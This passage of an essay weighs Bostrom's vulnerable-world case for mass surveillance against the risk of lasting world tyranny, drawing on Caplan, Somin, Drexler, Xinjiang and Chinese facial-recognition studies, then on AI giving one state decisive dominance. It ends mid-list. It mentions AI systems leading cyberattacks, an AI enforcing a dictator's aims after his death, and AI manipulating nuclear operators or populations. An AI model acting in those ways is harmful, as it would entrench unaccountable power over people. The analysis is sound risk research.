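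Bostrom's argument requires the destructive power of individuals to keep growing, and it is not clear that this power has grown. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to an early version of Bostrom's paper, wrote that he had never seen a data series showing that small groups could do more damage than before. He quoted Anders Sandberg, then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, who had compared weapons by how many people they could theoretically kill. Sandberg found that the deadliest weapons had improved spectacularly up to the hydrogen bomb, but that a nuclear weapon could kill only about as many people per dollar as an AK-47 rifle. Heavier weapons also needed large teams to support them.

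This is a good objection to Huemer, who extrapolates from a trend, but a weaker one to Bostrom, whose argument requires only one bad discovery. The Hiroshima bomb was about two thousand times as powerful as the largest ordinary bomb of the war, and nobody could have predicted it from the trend in earlier bombs. Still, if the past gives no evidence of growing danger, it is much harder to estimate how likely such a discovery is, and the strength of Bostrom's argument depends on that likelihood.

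Hanson also compares arguing from black balls to changing the law because of one extreme case, which lawyers regard as a mistake. More government saves the world in some extreme and unlikely scenarios and ruins it in others, and nobody knows how to weigh these scenarios against each other. He thinks Bostrom was too quick to treat the drawbacks of stronger governance as well known, and that researchers should look for new drawbacks as carefully as they look for new benefits.

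### Whether biology fits the model

Biological weapons are the nearest thing to easy nukes, because a disease can spread by itself. Hoover Institution's *Biosecurity Really* (2025) contrasts nuclear weapons with self-reproducing biological ones, whose effects might not stay near the place of release. It is more doubtful that biological weapons are easy to use, as the model also requires, because working with dangerous viruses has required practical laboratory skill that is hard to learn from written instructions. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, warns that tools combining AI with biology can reduce the expertise, time and money needed to design or make a biological weapon. In September 2025 scientists reported using an AI model to design whole genomes for new viruses, some of which worked in the laboratory. Those viruses infect only bacteria and were made by experts.

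The biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange estimates in *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, the summary of an interview, that there is a 1–2% chance of a viral pandemic in 2026 that AI helped to cause. He expects the chance to rise. Even if the annual chance stayed there, the chance of at least one such pandemic in 20 years would be between 18% and 33%. His estimate is an expert's judgement about something that has never happened. Most pandemics would also kill far less than 15% of humanity, as Covid-19 did, with a death toll of less than half of one percent.

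Moulange also worries about governments, and reports that the US State Department believes Russia, Iran and North Korea are pursuing biological weapons. Such programmes do not fit type 1. A government's own surveillance cameras will not stop it from making a virus. Outside inspectors might, so these programmes are an argument for an international authority more than for watching every citizen.

For now, biology looks closer to what Bostrom calls a grey ball, a technology that is moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks for people in some laboratories and a small number of closely monitored companies that make DNA for everyone else. These measures work as long as the dangerous steps still need specialists or special equipment. He regards them as partial and perhaps temporary.

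Better defences might make the Panopticon unnecessary in the future too. Huemer expects attackers to have the advantage in general, because destroying things costs less than protecting them. He cites missiles, which cost less to build than the systems that would intercept them. Defence may work better against disease, because good masks and air filters can block a virus that nobody has seen before, and people want them for ordinary illnesses anyway. But inventing these defences isn't enough. An attacker has to succeed only once, so masks would have to be in use almost everywhere.

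By Bostrom's definition, a technology is not a black ball once a cheap and adequate defence against it exists. He therefore favours speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. He and the optimists about defence disagree mainly about how many weapons will have no affordable defence, which nobody can know before those weapons are invented.

### Changing the attackers, or mapping the weapons

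The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes two additions to Bostrom's remedies. One is for researchers to map possible technologies and how they depend on each other, so that governments could avoid the dangerous branches instead of leaving invention to chance.

Such a map would help with steps that experts can already foresee. It would have been less useful in 1933, when Rutherford, who was as expert as anyone, dismissed the prospect of atomic power. An attacker could also use a good map to find dangerous research, and somebody would still have to stop every laboratory in the world from pursuing it.

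Ćirković also proposes reducing the apocalyptic residual by resisting totalitarian movements and trying to deradicalise the people they have damaged. He suggests that totalitarianism creates a significant part of the residual. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, surveillance introduced to stop attackers could produce more of them, which would seem to justify more surveillance.

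A character in a novel is weak evidence for this, and the same novel has an American billionaire who joins her because of extreme environmentalism. Aum Shinrikyo also grew up in a democracy. The vicious circle is still plausible, but it would have to be strong to outweigh effective policing. If surveillance doubled the number of attackers from 8,000 to 16,000 but stopped 99% of them, 160 would get through instead of 8,000, which would still be too many if any one of them could kill everyone.

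Bostrom estimates that changing enough people's motives to halve the residual would reduce the type 1 risk by only about 5 or 10%. A simple model shows why. Suppose the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000, and so on. Cutting the residual from 8,000 to 4,000 then prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between those two figures, which it does in about 8% of the cases where 8,000 attackers would be enough. But deradicalisation would cost far less than a trillion dollars a year, and nobody could use it to rule the world.

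### Whether the cure is more dangerous

The most serious objection is that a government able to prevent every private attack could do more harm than the attackers. Bostrom himself warns that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology captured it, there might be no other country left to show that a different system worked better. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries that a world government might decay, destroy civilization through its own decisions, or forbid people to settle other planets.

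The comparison depends on how permanent each outcome is. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of a black ball devastating civilization this century is 10%, and that global surveillance and governance would cut it to 2%. If devastation and a permanent tyranny are equally bad, the new powers are worthwhile as long as they raise the chance of such a tyranny by less than 8 percentage points. But Bostrom set his threshold for devastation well below extinction, so the survivors might rebuild within a few generations. If a permanent tyranny is four times as bad as devastation of that kind, the limit drops to 2 points. Huemer's black ball kills everyone, so preventing it would justify a much larger risk of tyranny.

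In a footnote, Bostrom considers rulers who would kill a large part of their own population to keep power or gain resources. Today this would usually provoke revolts and wreck the economy. An AI police force that could suppress any resistance and robots that could replace workers would remove both restraints. He adds that the same machines would weaken the motive, since rulers who were already secure and rich would gain less from killing. But rulers with such machines would also have little reason ever to give up power.

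## How a world government could keep power: Caplan, Drexler and evidence from China

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, George Orwell argued that the price of weapons helps decide who rules. He expected despotism when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, but thought a cheap and simple weapon gives ordinary people a chance. He thought the American and French revolutions had been possible because almost any country could make muskets. Tanks, battleships and bombers favoured governments, and he thought the atomic bomb, which only three or four countries could build, might rob the poor of "all power to revolt".

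Orwell predicted two or three super-states rather than a world government. They would be unable to conquer one another, would tacitly agree not to use the bomb against each other, and would rule everyone else between them. He thought the result might be "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity". He also thought that a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended the centralised police state. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, such weapons have nearly the opposite effect, because frightened citizens demand more police. Both could be right, because a cheap weapon endangers any government that does not watch its people, which gives every government a reason to watch them.

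Orwell's rule has many exceptions. Britain and France built nuclear weapons and remained democracies, while Stalin's police killed with pistols, labour camps and hunger. Price also matters less than Orwell thought if a weapon needs a large crew. Battleships were expensive, but each needed a crew of about a thousand, and in 1918 German sailors who refused to put to sea helped bring down the Kaiser. An armed drone that flies itself is cheap enough for rebels, but a ruler could buy a million of them without having to worry about a mutiny.

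### Succession and the example of other countries

In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether the main totalitarian governments of the twentieth century were short-lived because such governments are bound to fall or because the world was lucky. He defines a totalitarian government as one that tries to remake human nature, using an official ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the economy.

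Caplan thinks it was mostly luck that these regimes ended or softened. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, even while millions of their subjects starved. Later leaders softened their systems. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farmers return in effect to private farming, and Gorbachev's reforms got out of his control. Caplan points out that conditions were comparatively good when these reforms began, so hardship cannot explain them. The new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

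Caplan thinks they lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials were the most likely to travel and find this out. A government can cut off contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it cannot borrow foreign ideas and falls behind, until its neighbours can remove it at little risk to themselves. A totalitarian world government would not face this choice. Its officials would have nothing better to compare it with, and it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone. He therefore regards movement towards world government as the most dangerous political development.

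Caplan thinks better surveillance would make dissidents easier to catch but is "unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer", because the old methods already worked. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet population afraid. In his account, the real threat came from secret doubters inside the party. East Germany's experience supports his view. In 1989 roughly one East German in sixty worked or informed for the Stasi, the secret police, yet that October the security forces let about 70,000 people march through Leipzig. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, but the country's leaders had lost Moscow's backing and hesitated to order a massacre.

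North Korea is harder for Caplan to explain. The Kim family has twice passed power from father to son without needing new technology, even though South Korea, next door, is far richer and freer. China's trade and protection have helped, so North Korea may show only that an isolated state can survive if a powerful neighbour supports it. There are too few cases to be very confident in any theory of why these governments end, and Caplan counts the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one observation.

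### Technologies for choosing heirs, or doing without them

If succession is the weak point, the main worry is technology that would fix it. Caplan suggests that a government might one day use brain scans or genetic tests to keep sceptics out of the ruling party, use drugs to make people docile, or breed loyal citizens and raise them in state orphanages.

Even an unreliable loyalty test could help a world government keep power. Suppose one in ten candidates for leader secretly doubts the ideology, and a single doubter in power would dismantle the system. With a new leader every 25 years, the chance of a thousand years without a doubter in power is about 1.5%. Now suppose a brain scan detects 70% of the doubters and wrongly excludes 20% of the loyal candidates. Doubters would make up 4% of those who passed, and the chance of a thousand years without one in power would rise to about 20%. But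 loyal people can change their minds after taking office, and whoever runs the scanner can decide who becomes leader.

Life extension would postpone the problem. Caplan thinks that Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power today if they had been kept in peak condition. Some rulers have shown interest in life extension. According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions on longevity research that reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping discussing organ transplants and the prospect of living to 150.

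A ruler who never aged would still have ambitious colleagues. If they had a 2% chance of overthrowing him each year, his chance of lasting a thousand years would be about one in 600 million. To have an even chance of lasting that long, he would have to keep the yearly risk below 0.07%. A coup might only replace him with someone just as bad, so his system could outlast him, but its survival would again depend on the choice of successors. 80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator could also leave an AI system in charge of enforcing his aims after his death.

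### Caplan's 5%

Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years, and then last at least a thousand more, at 5%. He describes this as guesswork, meant to make his view precise enough to argue with. He also says how the figure would change under different conditions:

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
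| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

On these figures, political unification raises the risk 250-fold, while leaving genetic screening to the state instead of to parents only roughly triples it.

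Caplan's numbers are hard to reconcile with the rest of his chapter. If a single world state brings a 25% risk and the overall risk is 5%, the chance of such a state is at most 20%. Yet Caplan writes that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means at least 50%, his overall estimate should be at least 12.5%. He could reply that a world government might keep separate countries, as a federation does, but he would then need another estimate for the risk under a federation.

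The estimate also leaves out any world government that is authoritarian but doesn't try to remake its subjects. Caplan notes that authoritarian governments have been quite durable, and that contact with richer countries demoralises their officials only slightly. A world government that disarmed everyone, jailed its critics and otherwise left people alone might therefore be a more likely danger than a totalitarian one, though it would be less terrible.

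80,000 Hours made a rough calculation covering about the next century and put the chance of lasting totalitarianism below 1%. Caplan's estimate is similar, since 5% over a thousand years, spread evenly, is about 0.5% per century. The agreement is weak evidence for either figure, because both are informal guesses and 80,000 Hours had read Caplan. The 80,000 Hours calculation includes a 5% chance that a dictator who had the necessary technology and tried to entrench himself would succeed, which the organisation says could be much higher or lower. Caplan later wrote on Econlib, an economics website, that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger.

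### Nowhere to flee

A world government would also take away people's chance to leave. The law professor Ilya Somin makes this objection in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (2017), though he has no attachment to national sovereignty. In a later version for the Cato Institute, he supports free trade and a strong presumption in favour of open borders, and he considers nationalism one of the great evils of the modern world.

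Somin calls moving to another country "foot voting" and thinks it is in some ways better than voting at the polls. One ballot almost never decides an election, so voters have little reason to study the issues. A person choosing where to live gets the laws she chooses, so she has reason to learn about them. Governments that want to keep workers and businesses also have to treat them reasonably well. A world government could ignore this pressure, and its voters would have to judge policies for billions of people whose lives they knew little about.

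Emigration has limited governments less than this account implies. Fewer than 4% of the world's people live outside the country of their birth, and the people who most need to flee often cannot. Dictators have also used emigration to get rid of opponents. In 1980 Fidel Castro let about 125,000 Cubans sail to Florida and stayed in power for another 28 years. But exiles can publish what a censor forbids, and even when few people leave, the risk of losing those it most needs, such as engineers and doctors, limits how badly a government can treat them.

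Somin concedes that a world government might make it easier to move between regions, so people could still escape bad local laws, but not the central authority. He doubts that a federal constitution would keep that authority small, because central governments tend to gain powers in a crisis and keep them afterwards. He imagines a democratic world government with a 1% chance each year of turning into a dictatorship, and gives the chance over a century as 37%. That is the chance of avoiding dictatorship for the whole century; the chance of at least one is 63%, so the mistake understates his case. But democracies often become more secure as they age, and a dictatorship can end. Even if a world government existed, Somin would put the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two at far below 50%.

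### Rulers who would not need their people

Caplan's technologies would change who rules and how long they live, but the rulers would still need soldiers, police and workers. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that made nanotechnology famous, the engineer Eric Drexler considered what would happen if rulers no longer needed these people. He imagined molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves, and AI systems able to do skilled work.

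Drexler observed that states have always needed people because their power has rested on human labour. Mass murder has also been expensive and difficult to organise, yet totalitarian states killed millions of their own citizens. Advanced machines would make workers unnecessary and killing easy, so he feared that such states might discard their people. He considered that rulers might instead use the technology to pacify whole populations, as Caplan's docility drugs would, but thought a government willing to do that would more probably kill its people.

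The argument is strongest as a claim about bargaining power. If machines do the work and the fighting, people have nothing left to withhold, so they can't make a ruler treat them well. He might still do so out of kindness or habit.

Oil-rich states offer some evidence of how rulers behave when they need their people less. A government funded by oil exports can employ foreign workers and tax its citizens lightly. Many political scientists, though not all, find that oil wealth makes dictatorships less likely to become democracies. But the Gulf monarchies still gave their citizens government jobs, free health care and cheap electricity, partly because citizens who weren't needed as workers could still riot. Rulers with robot soldiers would lose that reason to be generous, because the robots could put down riots.

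People would still have to maintain and instruct the machines, at least until the machines could do that themselves. Suppose a ruler replaces an army of a million with machines that 200 engineers control. The engineers are much easier to watch and bribe than a million soldiers, but a conspiracy among them would be far more dangerous, since a few dozen might be able to take over the whole army. The lords Weber described preferred household servants to independent nobles for similar reasons, but household guards sometimes killed their masters. Partial automation would therefore protect a ruler from the public more than from his own staff.

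### Surveillance in Xinjiang

No government has machines like Drexler's, but China has gone furthest in using digital surveillance to control a population. Its most intensive system is in Xinjiang, a western region of about 25 million people, roughly half of them Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities. After several deadly attacks that the government blamed on Uyghur separatists, the authorities built a database, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It combines information from cameras, checkpoints, phones and police visits, and has flagged people for investigation for reasons such as using an unusual amount of electricity.

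According to a leaked official bulletin, the platform listed 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to camps for what the government called education and training, and arrested another 706. Outside researchers estimate that the camps held a million people or more at their peak. This was the kind of preventive policing that Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would do, but it targeted an ethnic group instead of people making weapons.

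Digital surveillance in Xinjiang made a large police force more effective but did not replace it. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted more than 90,000 police and security jobs advertised there in about a year from August 2016. The government also sent more than a million officials to stay in the homes of local families. Police used software to decide whom to question, but people still had to knock on doors, run the camps and guard the gates.

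Those people could also refuse, though the government could punish them for it. According to internal documents leaked in 2019, Wang Yongzhi, the official in charge of Yarkand county, quietly released more than 7,000 detainees, partly because he feared that mass detention would hurt the economy and his own career. His superiors found out and removed him, and in 2017 the party opened more than 12,000 investigations into members in Xinjiang over the campaign against separatism.

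### Facial recognition and protest

Xinjiang shows what a government can do when it concentrates its police on a small part of the country. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tests whether surveillance reduces protest more generally, by matching records of unrest with government purchases of facial recognition in places across China. The data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*.

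The economists found that local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. The second finding is hard to establish, because a drop in protests after the police buy cameras could mean that the original dispute had ended. To address this, the economists used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest regardless of what the police have bought. Weather that usually brought out protesters brought out fewer in places that had invested more in facial recognition.

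Beraja and colleagues also found that the firms with these contracts later developed more new software, for private customers as well as for the government. They suggest that repression and innovation could reinforce each other. In Caplan's theory, a totalitarian state that shuts out the world has trouble keeping up with its rivals. But if spending on repression also produces useful technology, the rivals may take much longer to pull ahead.

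This is good evidence that facial recognition deters some protests, but not that it keeps a government in power. Most Chinese protests are about wages, land or housing and do not threaten the Communist Party. The figures for unrest come from an automated database of news reports, which must miss most incidents. China's police counted 87,000 disturbances in 2005 alone, using a broader definition. If local officials who buy cameras also become better at keeping protests out of the news, the study would overstate the effect. The study also cannot distinguish people who have given up a grievance from people who are waiting for a safer moment to protest.

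The data end before the largest test so far, in November 2022. After a fire in Xinjiang's capital killed ten people, crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities protested against Covid lockdowns, and some called for Xi to resign. These cities had some of the densest camera networks in the world. Police used phone records and cameras to find protesters afterwards, and the street protests soon stopped. But in early December the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions. It was already under pressure from the economy and from outbreaks it could not contain, so the protests were only part of the reason.

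Protests have continued since. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, recorded nearly 1,400 protests in China in the third quarter of 2025, about 45% more than a year earlier. Some of the increase may be due to better counting. The technology has also spread to democracies. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which argues that AI systems enable authoritarianism by design, cites the British police's live facial recognition alongside studies of Xinjiang. An elected world government might therefore already have much of the equipment a later dictator would want.

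### What surveillance has not solved

A ruler who watches everyone may still be badly informed. Caplan notes that people in totalitarian states are afraid to pass on bad news, because warning of a disaster sounds disloyal. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Digital records can correct some lies, since a satellite image shows whether a field has been planted. But people who know they are being watched take more care to seem loyal, so a ruler with better cameras may learn less about what they think. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about a new virus. Surveillance had helped the police find him, and because his warning was true, reprimanding him left their superiors worse informed.

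Splits among the powerful are a more immediate danger to a government. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran a private army for the Russian government, sent a column of his fighters towards Moscow. Surveillance such as the facial recognition in the Moscow metro could not stop them, and few soldiers tried to. The mutiny ended only when Prigozhin accepted a deal, and he died in a plane crash two months later.

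Mass protest also still brings down governments. In the summer of 2024, Bangladesh's prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, shut off the internet and had hundreds of protesters killed, but she fled in August when the army would not keep shooting. Protests in Nepal forced out the prime minister in September 2025, days after his government blocked the main social media sites. In Madagascar the next month, an army unit joined the protesters and the president fled. None of these governments had a police system like China's, so their fall is weak evidence of how China would cope with a similar movement. But in Bangladesh and Madagascar, as in Moscow in 1991, the outcome depended largely on whether soldiers would obey.

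Hanson's demand for a data series applies equally to the claim that technology helps totalitarians. The closest to such a series comes from the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, who reported in 2020 that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000, but nearly 25 since then. This fits the idea that digital tools help rulers. But military coups also became rarer after the Cold War, for reasons that had little to do with computers, and very few of these dictatorships were totalitarian. Earlier technology may have weakened rulers instead. Caplan cites critics of Orwell who argue that photocopiers and fax machines helped people under communism to learn about the outside world and organise.

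### From one country to the whole world

All this evidence comes from governments that existed alongside other countries, and a world government would differ from them in ways that partly offset each other. Much of what is known about the Xinjiang camps comes from exiles, foreign satellite companies and documents that insiders leaked to foreign newspapers. Under a world government, there would be no foreign newspapers and no other country for exiles to flee to. China has also struggled to buy advanced computer chips because the United States restricts their sale, but no other country would exist to impose an embargo on a world government.

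But policing the whole world would be much harder. Xinjiang has less than 2% of China's population, and Beijing could send in officials and money from the rest of the country. Hiring police at the same rate per person for 8.2 billion people would mean about 30 million new posts, on top of the existing forces. The new police would have to come from the population they policed, unless the government sent people from one region to control another, as it could if some regions supported it and others did not. Regional commanders might also use their forces to break away. A world government would therefore gain more from automated police than China has gained, and would be more likely to lose power without them.

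Caplan's central claim, that a government without rivals would last much longer, has never been properly tested. The closest cases are old, ordinary despotisms. The Tokugawa shoguns ruled Japan for more than 250 years, mostly with very little foreign contact, and their rule collapsed within fifteen years of the arrival of American warships in 1853. That is roughly what Caplan would predict. But China's Ming dynasty, by far the strongest state in its region for much of its history, lost its capital in 1644 to Chinese rebels. Famine and taxes had driven many of them to revolt, and some were soldiers the government had failed to pay. Better surveillance might have found the rebels sooner, but the emperor would still have needed soldiers willing to fight them. In the hands of a world government, Drexler's machines would therefore be more dangerous than better surveillance.

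## Advanced AI as a route to dominance by one state

A government that replaced its soldiers and workers with machines, as Drexler imagined, might be impossible to overthrow at home, but it would still rule only its own country. To rule the world, it would need a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom defined this in 2014 as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025).

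Some people who work on AI expect it to give one country such an advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine and divides it into three steps. First, AI systems take over AI research, so the leading country pulls away from its rivals. It then uses its better AI to develop new weapons. Finally, it disarms its rivals or shuts down their AI programmes before they can respond. There is some evidence for the first step but very little for the last.

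### Whether a lead would grow

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. This would be like having a million researchers working day and night. Even if they made progress only ten times as fast, a decade of AI development would take a year. A rival that started automating its research six months later would end that year about five years behind, measured at today's pace. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Amadori and colleagues, thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive.

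A million automated researchers would not make research a million times faster, because they would have to share computer chips and wait for the same experiments. The parts of the work that AI could not speed up would soon take most of the time. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to do at least 90% of it, even if it did that part instantly.

AI already does a large share of some of this work. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (January 2026) reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for the products of Anthropic, a leading American AI company. Dario Amodei, the company's head, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that in two years AI models had gone from barely completing a line of code to writing all or almost all of the code for some Anthropic engineers. But programming is only one part of research. Suppose it takes up half of researchers' time and AI does 90% of it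 instantly. If the rest of the work takes as long as before, research becomes only about 1.8 times as fast.

There is good evidence that AI is taking over parts of AI research, but it is still conjecture that this will let one country pull far ahead. Rivals can automate their research too. If two countries did so at the same time, the leader would stay the same number of months ahead, although each month would mean a larger gap in capability.

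### How far ahead the United States is

In January 2026 Amodei described China as second only to the United States in AI capabilities and the country most likely to overtake it. According to Forethought, the Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model by copying American training techniques and improving on them. DeepSeek then let anyone download the model. Open models limit how far other countries can fall behind, since any country with enough chips can run them.

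A country can lead in AI without leading in military power. If its models do better on tests of coding and scientific reasoning, it may still be no better than its rivals at finding a submarine or building a million drones. A lead in AI is also hard to measure from outside, because companies may have stronger models they have not released.

The American lead in chips may matter more, because a country needs chips to run thousands of automated researchers. Amodei wrote that China was several years behind the United States in making the most advanced chips in quantity. He used this estimate to argue against selling chips to China, though such sales would also help his company's Chinese competitors. His argument implies that the lead is temporary, and if China catches up before AI transforms research, the lead will have given the United States little lasting advantage.

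### New weapons and cyberattacks

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of military advantage. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower others in most conflicts, but they could still destroy its cities with nuclear weapons. One with a "strategic monopoly" could defeat their nuclear forces as well. Only a strategic monopoly would clearly give a country a decisive strategic advantage over Russia or China.

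AI could speed up weapons development by speeding up research in general. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI is likely to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. It predicts the fastest progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and slower progress where experiments are slow or expensive. Many weapons, such as drones, fall into the second group, because engineers have to test them, factories have to produce them in large numbers, and armed forces have to learn to use them. AI might eventually run the factories too, but the country would first need enough robots.

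Cyberattacks avoid most of this delay, because a country can copy an AI hacker as soon as it has one. The evidence for them is also stronger, since Amodei reported that AI had already led large-scale cyberattacks, including some for state-sponsored espionage. A much better AI hacker might be able to shut down a rival's power grid, banks and communications all at once.

That would be a terrible attack, but it might not give the attacker dominance. Evidence that AI can break into computers does not yet show that it can disarm a great power. The victim could repair its systems, and if its nuclear forces still worked, it could retaliate. Amodei also thinks cyber defence has some hope of keeping up with attack. A rival only slightly behind could use its own AI to find and fix many of the same weaknesses.

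### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Deterrence depends on forces that can survive a surprise attack, and AI might threaten those forces. Hendrycks and colleagues mention sensors that would reveal submarines, systems that would locate every mobile missile launcher, and defences that would shoot down any remaining missiles. Amodei adds that AI might manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He does not claim to know whether any of this is possible, but he thinks too much is at stake to assume it is not.

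An attacker would need almost perfect reliability. Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and the attacker wants a 90% chance of destroying them all. If each attack succeeds or fails independently, the attacker needs about a 99.9% chance of destroying each launcher. In practice the chances would not be independent. A sensor that could find one submarine might find all of them, but an unknown flaw could also make it miss all of them. The attacker could never rehearse the whole operation, so even a government whose AI predicted a high chance of success might not dare to try.

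The other country would also respond, perhaps by building more launchers and decoys, using its own AI to hide them, or preparing to fire as soon as it detected an attack. The last response would protect its deterrent but make accidental war more likely. No public evidence shows that any country can find all of a great power's submarines and mobile missiles. Defeating nuclear deterrence is the most speculative step in the military argument, and the route to world government through dominance depends heavily on it.

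Amodei suggests that a country might avoid this problem by taking over others through surveillance and propaganda, without giving them an obvious reason to use nuclear weapons. Nobody knows whether AI could do this. If it could, deterrence would be of little use, since no government would launch missiles just because its citizens had come to agree with a foreign AI system.

Amadori and colleagues also describe people who reject the whole argument. They hold the "replacement" view that AI will do much, perhaps nearly all, of the work that people do now, but will not lead to weapons that let one country defeat all others. They could expect fast AI progress, with great advances in medicine and industry, and still think that several countries will keep the ability to retaliate.

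### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone, if its economy grew so large that everyone else's output was trivial by comparison. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 2% a year while the other uses advanced AI to grow faster. The table shows three possible rates for the leader. The lowest adds the 3.8 percentage points that AI agents could contribute in a growth model from RAND, an American research organisation. The other two, 10% and 20%, are the ends of the range Amodei thinks might be possible.

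| Leader's yearly growth | Leader's size relative to the follower after 20 years | Years until the leader produces 99% of their combined output |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | 2.1 times | 126 |
| 10% | 4.5 times | 61 |
| 20% | 26 times | 28 |

At the lowest rate, the leader would be much richer after a generation but far from able to ignore its rival. Even at 20%, the rival would have decades to react.

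Forethought considers a more extreme possibility, in which growth keeps speeding up. If AI and robots can do all the work, a country can spend its output on more of them, and they will produce more output to spend in the same way. In Forethought's simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose one economy is 10% larger than another, and they start out growing by 3.3% and 3% a year. After 20 years the larger one is 29% ahead, and after 30 years it is 11 times as large. A few months later its output in the model becomes infinite, so the model cannot describe a real economy for long. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

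Trade would narrow the gap, because followers could buy the leader's AI services. In the 20% example, if trade raised the follower's growth from 2% to 12%, the leader's economy would be 4 times as large as the follower's after 20 years, instead of 26 times. Forethought expects much of the new production to happen outside the leading country. For example, American AI systems might teach German workers to build robots in existing German factories.

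Forethought thinks a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else, because the other countries could still trade with each other if it stopped trading with them. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. An eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, would give it a share of 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

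Imitation could stop the gap from widening. If the follower could copy every advance five years later, it would also grow by 20% a year, and the leader would stay about 2.5 times as large as the follower. Spying might shorten the delay to two years, which would leave the leader only 1.4 times as large. But a delay matters much more if growth is faster. If output doubled every month, a follower just six months behind would be one sixty-fourth of the leader's size.

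Countries have had mixed success in copying foreign technology. Japan and South Korea caught up quickly by adopting it. But according to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, Britain's income per person was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. China, which has advanced factories and many scientists, is in a much better position to copy AI than Mali was to copy the steam engine.

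To keep its discoveries secret, the leading state would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales, because customers can take robots apart and train their own models on the answers of the AI systems they pay for. A reader replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong argues that spying would become much harder once AI systems did the research, because no human would know the secrets. That is plausible for the research, but less so for products used all over the world.

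Forethought thinks the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. A coalition of democracies might make that effort against authoritarian countries, or a small group that had seized power in the leading country might make it. The leading country might then make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. All of this depends on growth that no economy has achieved.

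### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that democracies work together to gain such a lead. They would secure their supply of chips, develop AI quickly, and deny their adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. They would use AI to become militarily superior and share its benefits with countries that supported them. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off giving up the competition than fighting a stronger opponent.

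Amodei hoped this could produce an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the advantage they had at the end of the Cold War. He called the plan his best guess and said it would be very difficult. It resembles Russell's proposal for an American-led confederation that would press the Soviet Union to join, although Amodei does not propose an ultimatum. The Soviet leaders of the 1940s might have seen little difference between the two plans, since both would have required them to accept permanent military inferiority in return for a promise of good treatment.

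Some critics think the attempt itself would be too dangerous. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, argues that Amodei's strategy is fundamentally flawed and against America's own security interests. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list seven things an American national AI project would have to do:

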